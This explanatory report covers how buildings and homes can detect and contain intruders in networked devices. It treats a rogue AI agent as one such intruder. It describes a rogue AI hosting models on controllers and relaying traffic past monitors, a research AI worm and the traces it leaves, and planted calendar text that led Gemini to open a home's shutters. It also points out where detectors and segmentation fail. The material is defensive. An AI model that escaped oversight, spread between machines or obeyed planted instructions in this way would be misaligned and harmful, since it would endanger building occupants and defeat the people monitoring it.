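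Passive monitoring covers only the traffic that passes the monitoring point. Many field controllers connect to their supervisory controller over serial wiring, and a monitor on the main network doesn't capture commands sent over it. If an intruder took over the supervisory controller, the monitor might record the break-in but not what the intruder then did to equipment such as ventilation dampers.

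Home devices get many of their commands through the manufacturer's cloud, so the manufacturer is often better placed than the owner to notice misuse. For example, a simple automatic limit on the number of devices each customer's token could access might have alerted DJI when one token gave access to thousands of robot vacuums.

### A manufacturer's list of permitted contacts

*Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019) describes a standard, known as MUD or RFC 8520, in which a manufacturer declares which services and devices its product should contact. The paper gives the example of a light bulb, which doesn't need to contact a news site or a printer.

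When the bulb joins a network, it sends out a web address. A program called a MUD manager, which may run on the router, downloads a file from that address and checks the manufacturer's digital signature. It then turns the file into rules for the network. The rules might allow the bulb to connect only to the online service that lets its owner control it from a phone. The network can block any other connection or raise an alarm.

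Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD), in which a manufacturer lists the network connections its device needs, is well suited to detecting relaying, because a relay has to contact machines that the manufacturer would have no reason to list. It could also reveal the download of a model from an unlisted server. It is much weaker against control through the vendor cloud, because the manufacturer has to list that connection. The planted calendar invitation that made Gemini open a home's shutters would not have broken MUD rules.

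The standard also leaves out general-purpose computers, since their makers can't predict what people will use them for. These include the PC that runs a BMS, the most plausible host for a rogue AI in an ordinary building. Lear and colleagues describe the contents of a MUD file as "not directives, but suggestions", and leave the final decision to whoever runs the network. The file is also only as trustworthy as the manufacturer, so it would have been little help with TV boxes whose maker had installed the malware.

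Few devices come with such a file. The US standards agency NIST published a guide to using MUD in homes and small businesses, *Securing Small-Business and Home Internet of Things (IoT) Devices* (Dodson, Polk and colleagues, 2021). *From Source Code to Network Profile* (Lotto, Almenhali and colleagues, 2026) still describes adoption as limited. One reason is that in a large company, several teams may each know only part of what a device communicates.

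Owners can try to build the list of a device's expected connections themselves by watching its traffic, but one established tool needs four to six months of traffic to do this. Even then, it can miss rare events, such as an emergency update, and the resulting rules might block them. If the device was already infected, the list would include the malware's contacts. Lotto and colleagues built a tool that works from the device's source code instead. It found all the expected connections in a test, but the test used common Linux networking programs rather than a commercial product's software.

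Networks that use MUD normally check that a MUD file is genuine but not that it belongs to the device presenting it, so they can apply the wrong rules. *FIDEM* (Lotto, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness and proposes a cryptographic check that adds about 5 milliseconds when a device joins the network.

### What internet providers and AI companies can see

An internet provider can tell when a home contacts a known botnet server. It usually can't tell which device is responsible, because all the devices behind a home router share one public address. But it knows who the customer is, which security researchers generally don't.

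*Am I Infected?* (2025) describes a service that tells people whether a device on their connection seems to be infected. It uses decoy devices and blocks of unused internet addresses, where any incoming traffic is suspicious. Malware that searches the internet for new victims will often reach one of these by chance. Less active malware may never do so, and a TV box that only relayed traffic would probably go unnoticed. The service can also give a false alarm for up to a day after the owner has fixed the problem.

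AI agents produce recognisable network traffic. An agent alternates between querying its model for the next action and carrying out that action, and *ANT* (2026) reports bursts of traffic near the start of each action. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes AgentPrint, a program that identifies agents without decrypting anything they send. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), AgentPrint achieved an F1 score of 0.866. This score combines the share of cases a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

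This method is promising for finding relays that carry messages between an agent and a distant model. But it needs equipment at a point the traffic passes through, and a recogniser trained on each agent and each AI provider. It might miss a rogue agent running an unfamiliar program. The result is only a probability, and it doesn't identify the program or person responsible.

Searching internet traffic for rogue agents also threatens privacy. In another study that *Detecting Shadow AI* summarises, researchers worked out the topic of 53% of an AI assistant's encrypted responses. An internet provider that searched all its customers' traffic could learn a great deal about what they discuss with ordinary agents.

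AI companies can read what an agent sends to their models, so they don't have to guess from traffic patterns. If an agent asked a commercial model how to get past a chiller's login, the company could notice and close the account. It would still have to tell the agent apart from the many security professionals who ask similar questions for good reasons. If the agent runs an open-weight model on its own server or a hijacked one, no AI company sees the requests.

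### How well do detectors work in tests?

Most household and building devices do the same few things every day, so researchers often train a detector on normal traffic alone and have it flag anything different. N-BaIoT, a well-known early example from 2018, used neural networks trained on the normal traffic of commercial devices. According to Korkmaz and colleagues, it performed strongly against Mirai and a similar botnet.

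Korkmaz and colleagues tested a newer detector on a small computer with a motion sensor. They attacked the computer in eight ways, each at three intensities, and the detector caught all 24 attacks. Every minute, it checked the previous four minutes of traffic. It flagged 115 of the 118 periods that included an attack (97.5%) and 4 of the 137 harmless ones (2.9%).

At that rate, one device would produce about 42 false warnings a day. The system acts only after three abnormal results in a row, which should remove many of them. It then disconnects the device in about a third of a second, so a mistake means losing a working sensor. The attacks were mostly floods of traffic and similar abuses, some as slow as one message a second. The researchers didn't test a relay or a single unwanted command, and they don't claim that the results apply to other devices.

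*MADEA* (2025) combines traffic monitoring with attestation, in which a device has to prove that its software is unchanged. False alarm rates varied widely between products. A Google Home Mini speaker had a rate of 9.29% under one rule for matching traffic and 0.51% under another, while one smart bulb had 0.18% and 0.00%. A speaker does many more things than a bulb, so its normal behaviour is harder to define. This makes it harder to detect a device hosting an AI, because home devices with enough memory for a model tend to have varied traffic.

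The most relevant study for buildings is Manzella and Hastings (2026), *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models*. They simulated a small heating and cooling system with a central controller, an air handler, two units that adjust the air to separate zones, and a chiller. Temperatures drifted realistically, and the controller followed a daily timetable. The researchers trained five detectors on normal traffic and tested them against six attacks. These are the results for the best one overall:

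| Attack | Attack messages caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flood of requests to read values | over 99% | 99% |
| Flood of requests to find devices | over 99% | 98% |
| Mapping the network | 99% | 93% |
| Changing important settings | 93% | 68% |
| Sudden false sensor readings | 95% | 65% |
| Replayed old sensor readings | 87% | 56% |

The attacks in the last three rows are the closest to control by a rogue AI, and the detector made the most mistakes on them. A few commands to change a temperature look much like the ones the controller sends every morning and evening. Another detector did better on changed settings, where 85% of its alarms were correct, but it missed more than 99% of the messages in both floods. A building might therefore need more than one detector.

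The figures in the last column would be much worse in a real building, because attacks made up a large part of the test traffic. If messages changing important settings were a hundred times rarer relative to normal traffic, and the detector's error rates stayed the same, the share of alarms that were correct would fall from 68% to about 2%.

Manzella and Hastings hid the network addresses from the detectors because all the attacks came from one machine, which the detectors could have learned to recognise. This made the test harder than real life. Detectors in a real building would use the addresses, and a command from an unknown machine would be an obvious warning. The addresses would help less if the intruder had taken over a machine that normally sends commands.

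### Do laboratory results hold in real buildings and homes?

Intrusion detectors often do badly on networks they weren't trained on. *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection* (Guerra-Manzanares and Huang, 2026) tested detectors on four collections of traffic from household and industrial devices. They were typically about 90% accurate when trained and tested on the same collection, but accuracy fell to around 50% on a different one. Many still caught most attacks, but only by also flagging a great deal of harmless traffic.

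The detectors had no chance to adjust to the new network, so this was a strict test. A few combinations of training and test networks worked fairly well, including training on an imitation office and testing on an imitation smart home. Still, the results give buyers strong reason not to expect a detector trained elsewhere to reach its advertised accuracy.

*ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026), a system for organisations with small budgets, shows how much the choice of test matters. On a recording of one botnet, it wrongly flagged 2 of about 12,000 harmless events, or 0.017%. On another recording, its fast first stage wrongly flagged 6.61%, and it needed a second, more careful stage to remove most of these errors.

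Training the detector on the building's own traffic should help, but normal behaviour changes with the seasons, holidays and new tenants. A detector trained only on July traffic might raise an alarm when the heating came on in October. Manzella and Hastings accept that their simulation can't fully represent a working building. For homes, *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) finds extensive theoretical work on methods for recognising devices by their traffic, but a gap in knowledge about how practical they are to deploy. None of these studies tested a detector against a rogue AI agent in an occupied building or home.

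### Who would check the alarms?

Suppose a large office building has 2,000 devices, and its detector has a false alarm rate of 0.1% per device per day:

2,000 × 0.001 = 2 false alarms a day, or about 730 a year

If a detector raises 730 false alarms in a year and each takes 20 minutes to check, staff will spend about 240 hours, or six working weeks, checking them. If the detector also catches the year's one real intrusion, only one of its 731 alarms will be real.

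A rate of 0.1% per device per day is also much stricter than it sounds. In Manzella and Hastings' simulation, the controller polls each device every 30 seconds during working hours and every minute overnight, or about 2,000 times a day. To meet the target, a detector that judged each poll separately could wrongly flag only about one poll in 2 million. If it wrongly flagged 1% of polls, the building would get 40,000 false alarms a day. A percentage from a study therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it refers to messages, minutes or days.

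In an office building, the alarms would normally go to the IT security team or an outside monitoring company. The people who receive them can see that a laptop sent a command to a chiller at 11 p.m., but they may not know that a technician was repairing the chiller. The facilities team would know, so the two groups need an agreed way to contact each other, including at night. Many smaller buildings have no security team, and the contractor who installed the controllers may be the only person able to interpret an alarm.

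A home with 20 devices would get about seven false alarms a year at the same rate. The person receiving them probably doesn't know which addresses a light bulb should contact. They could restart the device, look for an update or ask the manufacturer, but none of these would reliably show whether the alarm was real. After a few false alarms, many people would ignore the next warning. A router company or internet provider could check alarms for many homes at once and notice when the same model of device began misbehaving in all of them.

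### Traces of an AI worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* lists several traces that the Toronto researchers' worm consistently left as it spread: regular connections back to its other machines on unusual network ports, new login keys on the machines it had entered, and the same stolen passwords used on one machine after another. Existing monitoring tools can look for all three, although the login keys would be hard to find on a device that doesn't let its owner inspect its files.

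*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* also warns that these traces came from a prototype that the researchers deliberately didn't design to hide. Another AI worm might not leave them, so their absence wouldn't prove that a network was clean. The experiments ran without defensive software, so they can't show how often a real monitoring system would have caught the worm.

The worm spread slowly enough that someone who read an early alarm the next morning could still have protected most of the network. The researchers expect defenders to have less time as models get faster. The intrusion in Booz Allen's mock factory took 16 minutes, so an alarm read the next morning would have been too late.

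## How can these devices be kept isolated?

Because an alarm may come too late, the network has to limit how far an intruder can go. Owners can do this with segmentation, which divides the network so that each device can reach only the machines it needs.

### Dividing a building into zones

Suppose a building has 400 controllers on one undivided network. An intruder who takes over one of them can send messages to the other 399. If the owner divides the controllers into eight zones of 50, the intruder can reach only 49 others directly, plus a gateway that guards the way out of the zone. Counting each direction separately, the number of direct routes between controllers falls by 88%:

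400 × 399 = 159,600 routes before, and 400 × 49 = 19,600 after

IEC 62443, an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, groups equipment that needs similar protection into zones and links the zones through controlled connections called conduits. Dividing a building by floor may therefore be a poor choice. Niedermaier recommends separating heating and cooling, access control and fire systems, so that a hijacked temperature controller has no route to the door locks.

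Each conduit also needs rules, because a gateway that forwards all traffic provides no protection. The gateway to the heating zone might accept commands only from the BMS server and block all connections to the internet. A hijacked controller in that zone then couldn't relay traffic to the outside, and nobody could download a model to it directly.

*A test environment for evaluating the cybersecurity of building automation* (Marek, Oberli and colleagues, 2025) describes a small working example at a Swiss university. Its 27 BACnet devices are divided among six "sites", each representing a complete zone of a building. Every site has its own virtual network (VLAN), which the switch keeps separate from the others even though they share equipment. A single BACnet router is the only way into each site, and a central firewall controls the traffic between sites.

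Segmentation does little against an intruder on the BMS server, because that server has to command every zone. Segmentation can also have gaps. Ordinary BACnet devices find one another by broadcasting to their local network, so installers often add a forwarding device to carry these broadcasts between zones. Niedermaier warns that a badly configured forwarding device can expose the network to more attackers. An undocumented mobile modem is worse, because it bypasses the gateway completely.

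### Does segmentation slow real intrusions?

One of the best-known failures of isolation began in 2013, when criminals stole a refrigeration contractor's login to systems at Target, an American retailer. They moved from those systems to the shops' payment terminals and took about 40 million card numbers. The login was for tasks such as billing, not for operating refrigerators. A US Senate staff report concluded that Target seemed not to have isolated its most sensitive systems properly.

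The more recent evidence is mixed. In Booz Allen's mock factory, segmentation slowed the AI models, but they often found another route. Ica said the attack on its Swedish supermarkets reached only stores whose connections were outside its central network. Neither case is a controlled comparison, and the Ica stores may have differed in other ways.

Even an imperfect gateway can help a good deal. Suppose a worm takes over all 50 controllers in its first zone and has a 30% chance of getting into each of the other seven. If it also takes over every controller in the zones it enters, the average total is:

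50 + 7 × 50 × 0.3 = 155 controllers, instead of 400

With three independent attempts on each gateway, the average rises to about 280. Segmentation therefore works best when someone notices the failed attempts and responds. The Toronto researchers tested their worm on a network without segmentation.

### Secure versions of BACnet and KNX

Segmentation limits which machines can send commands to a controller, but a controller that uses the original BACnet still accepts commands from any machine that can reach it. BACnet Secure Connect (BACnet/SC) encrypts messages and restricts which devices can communicate, according to *How Digital Certificates are Used in BACnet/SC* (2026). Each device holds a digital certificate, a file that identifies it and is signed by an authority the building's owner trusts. Devices connect through a central hub, and either side can refuse a connection if the other's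 certificate isn't valid.

Requiring each device to present a valid certificate would stop an intruder who connected an unknown laptop to the network, but not one who had taken over the building management system's server. The server has a valid certificate, which identifies the device but not the person or program using it. *Learn How BACnet Secure Connect Is Changing System Integration* (2025), a summary of a vendor's event, lists authentication like that of an office network as a future improvement.

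KNX Secure has two parts. KNX IP Secure protects messages on the computer network, and KNX Data Secure protects them from one device to another, including on the building's wiring. Each secure device comes with its own key on a label. The installer scans this key into the configuration software, which then gives the device a new one. An ordinary KNX device can't read a message protected by Data Secure, so a light switch and every lamp it controls would have to support it.

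The cost depends mainly on how much equipment the owner has to replace. Switching to BACnet/SC may not require replacing old controllers, because a router can connect them to the secure network. Beckhoff lists compatibility with existing BACnet systems as one of the standard's three aims. Albireo Energy (2026), a company that installs building controls, recommends keeping older controllers in a separate segment while new equipment uses the secure version. But the old controllers still accept commands from any machine in their segment.

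Certificates expire, so labour is a continuing cost. If a technician needed ten minutes to renew each one by hand, a building with 400 controllers would require about 67 hours of work per round of renewals. A missed renewal can disconnect working equipment. Albireo Energy warns that without built-in certificate management, BACnet/SC becomes expensive to support and prone to outages. Albireo has a commercial interest in selling such systems, but Marek and colleagues also conclude that secure protocols need more IT work throughout a building's life.

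That helps explain why few sites use them. Umbelino also blames the cost and long life of existing hardware, while Marek and colleagues point out that IT departments rarely take part when installers set up building controls. The facilities manager may never have handled a certificate, and the contractor may have no agreement to maintain the certificates after the building opens.

A secure protocol doesn't fix flaws in a device's own software. In February 2025, Marek and colleagues invited security experts to attack the equipment in their test environment. The experts found passwords that owners couldn't change, secret keys stored in the software, and web pages through which an intruder might take full control of a device. The manufacturers were working on fixes when the paper appeared. Marek and colleagues knew of no earlier research specifically on the security of BACnet/SC and KNX Secure,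 so these standards have had little independent testing.

### Contractors and updates

DIVD recommends that contractors connect through a VPN, which encrypts traffic and makes technicians log in before reaching any equipment. The owner can give each technician a separate account, require a code from a phone as well as a password, and allow access only to the relevant zone and only while the work lasts. A password stolen from one site would then be useless at the contractor's other sites. It's harder to close a connection that the equipment itself needs, and Marek and colleagues note that manufacturers increasingly promote cloud products that need permanent remote access.

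Updates are another route into a device. With signed updates, the manufacturer adds a digital signature to each new version, and the device refuses any version whose signature doesn't match. Secure start-up applies the same check whenever the device turns on. A small, unalterable program built into the chip checks the next program before running it, and that program checks the one after it.

These checks make it much harder for an intruder to leave a relay or a model on a device permanently, but malware that exploits a flaw in the running software can still work until the next restart. The checks don't stop unwanted commands, because the intruder is using the manufacturer's own software. They also don't protect against a dishonest manufacturer, which could sign malware itself, as a company like Videostrong could have done with its TV boxes.

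### What a household can do

Many home routers offer a guest network, which is a simple form of segmentation. If the owner puts the TV box, cameras and vacuum on it, a hijacked device can't easily reach the family's laptops. The devices may still reach one another unless the router also blocks that. Some products work only when the owner's phone is on the same network.

Automatic updates and a different password for each account help too. Ecovacs blamed reused passwords when strangers took over its vacuums. A second login step, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, would normally block that kind of break-in. Once a manufacturer stops fixing security flaws, the owner should replace the device or disconnect it from the internet. Some devices, such as lamps, may still work offline, but a camera that streams to a phone may not.

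Putting a device on a separate network doesn't help when the vendor's cloud is at fault. A guest network couldn't have stopped DJI's servers from giving a stranger access to a vacuum's camera. The owner's only reliable defence would have been to disconnect the vacuum from the internet or unplug it.

Smart devices that run locally don't depend on a manufacturer's server. A hub such as the Home Assistant Green can control many lights, locks and thermostats this way, and Matter, an industry standard for smart-home products, is designed for local control. Hobbyists have written software that replaces the cloud service for some robot vacuums, although secure boot can prevent owners from installing it.

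Local operation is less convenient for the owner. Many voice assistants and phone notifications stop working, and controlling the heating from outside the home requires a VPN or a similar connection. The household also has to install updates and keep backups. A neglected local hub could be less safe than a well-run cloud service, and one with enough memory could host a small model. Local operation suits locks and cameras best, because a cloud failure has more serious consequences for them than for a lamp.

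### Limits on AI assistants

Segmentation can't stop an AI assistant from misusing a connection its owner has approved, so the owner has to limit what the assistant can do with that connection.

An AI assistant in a flat might have permission to read the thermostat, switch lights and lock the front door, but not to unlock the door or turn off the alarm. The hub could also reject any heating target below 16°C or above 23°C, and any second change within ten minutes. The hub or the device has to enforce these limits. Instructing the model to be careful is much weaker, because text planted in its input can override the instruction and the model may make a mistake.

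The same approach works in shops and offices. A refrigeration controller that rejected unsafe temperatures would not have accepted a target of 50°C. A temperature limit wouldn't have stopped the attackers in Belgium, who used the defrost function, so the controller would also need to limit how long and how often it defrosts. If the account that sends commands can also change the limits, an intruder with that account can remove them.

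Unlocking a door or silencing an alarm should need a person's approval. The hub should send the approval request rather than the assistant, so that a hijacked assistant can't describe "unlock the front door" as "update the calendar". The owner should answer on a separate device that the assistant doesn't operate, because an assistant that can press buttons on the owner's phone could approve its own request.

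These measures work the same way whether the assistant is following planted text, misunderstanding its owner or acting as a rogue AI. It's better to let the assistant switch lights freely and ask for approval only for a few serious actions, so that people keep reading the requests.

### Cleaning or replacing an infected device

Restarting a device removes malware like Mirai, but the owner should disconnect the device first and change its password before reconnecting it. If malware survives a restart, the owner needs to reset the device and install the manufacturer's latest software. They should also change the passwords of any accounts connected to the device.

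Technicians need to clean many devices together, because one infected device that they miss can reinfect the rest, as happened in the Toronto experiments. One approach is to close the gateways, clean one zone at a time, and reopen each gateway only after replacing every password and login key that the intruder could have copied. Technicians also need clean backups of the controllers' programs, stored where an intruder on the BMS server can't change them. If a server hosted a model, they should reinstall the server from scratch, because deleting only the weights would leave the intruder's other programs in place.

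Replacing a device is the only sensible option if it came with the malware, if no fixed software exists, or if the owner can't tell whether a reset worked. This applies to most BADBOX-type TV boxes, which cost little to replace. Replacing an old chiller controller could cost much more, so an owner might keep it running without a network connection until the next renovation.

### What the law requires of manufacturers

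The European Union (2024) set the broadest rules in its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software that can connect to other devices or networks. From 11 December 2027, new products must have secure default settings, prevent unauthorised access, protect commands and settings from unauthorised changes, and be able to receive security updates. Manufacturers generally have to tell customers when support will end and fix security flaws for at least five years after sale, or for less time if people won't use the product that long.

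The act also applies to many vendor clouds. Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025) counts the manufacturer's remote data processing as part of a product if one of the product's functions depends on it. Home assistants, smart locks and security cameras are on a list of "important" products that face stricter checks. Ordinary heating controllers aren't on the list, so their manufacturers can usually assess their own compliance.

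The act's reporting duties already apply, having begun on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page explains that a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties also cover older products, so they probably applied to the supermarket controllers that attackers took over in October. Faster reports might have helped other shops prepare, but they would not have changed any default passwords.

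The UK's product security rules, in force since 29 April 2024, ban universal default passwords on consumer products that can connect to the internet or a network. Manufacturers must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and say how long they will provide security updates. The rules don't set a minimum period for updates, and they don't cover controllers sold only to businesses.

The US has a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, which isn't on any products yet. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted the programme's rules in 2024, but its lead administrator withdrew in December 2025, partly because of the FCC chairman's concerns about the company's ties to China. The FCC (2026) announced in April that an industry group, the ioXt Alliance, would take over. In October the FCC asked for comments on how to run the programme. *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust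 Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026) lists the label's design, certificate renewal and checks on products after sale among the open questions.

*FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that the security requirements for the label aren't final. The FCC commissioner in charge wants labels on products in 2027. The label will cover a consumer device and the app and cloud service it needs, but not industrial equipment. It's too early to tell which flaws the label would prevent.

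The EU and UK rules would have had very different effects on the flaws behind earlier incidents, if they had applied when the products went on sale:

| Flaw | EU Cyber Resilience Act | UK rules |
|---|---|---|
| Shared factory passwords on home cameras (Mirai) | Probably prevented | Prevented |
| Default passwords on supermarket controllers | Probably prevented | Not covered |
| DJI's servers accepting one owner's token for other vacuums | Prohibited, though DJI could still have missed the mistake | No effect |
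| Malware in new TV boxes | Prohibited, though a dishonest manufacturer could hide it | No effect |
| BACnet commands with no check on the sender | Probably prevented | Not covered |
| Delta Controls devices unpatched for six years | Little effect, since a fix already existed | Not covered |
| Planted text that made Gemini operate a home | Unclear | No effect |

The EU act lets a manufacturer and a business customer agree to different default settings for a tailor-made product, an exception that could matter for buildings. The act also puts most of its duties on manufacturers, importers and sellers, so it wouldn't stop a contractor from connecting a compliant controller directly to the internet.

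The US has gone further with robots, but its restrictions depend on where they are made. In July 2026, Law360's *Humanoids, Other Robotics Added To FCC's Nat'l Security List* reported that the FCC had restricted the import and marketing of humanoids and other advanced robots newly produced abroad. The measure also covers four-legged robots (Agarwal, 2026, *The US government just blacklisted foreign-made robots and power inverters*). It could keep new Unitree models off the American market, but it doesn't fix the ones people already own or require American manufacturers to avoid the same Bluetooth flaw.

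Old equipment is also the main gap in the EU act. Apart from the reporting duties, the act doesn't apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them later. Industrial controllers stay in service so long that some without the act's protections could still be running buildings in the 2050s.
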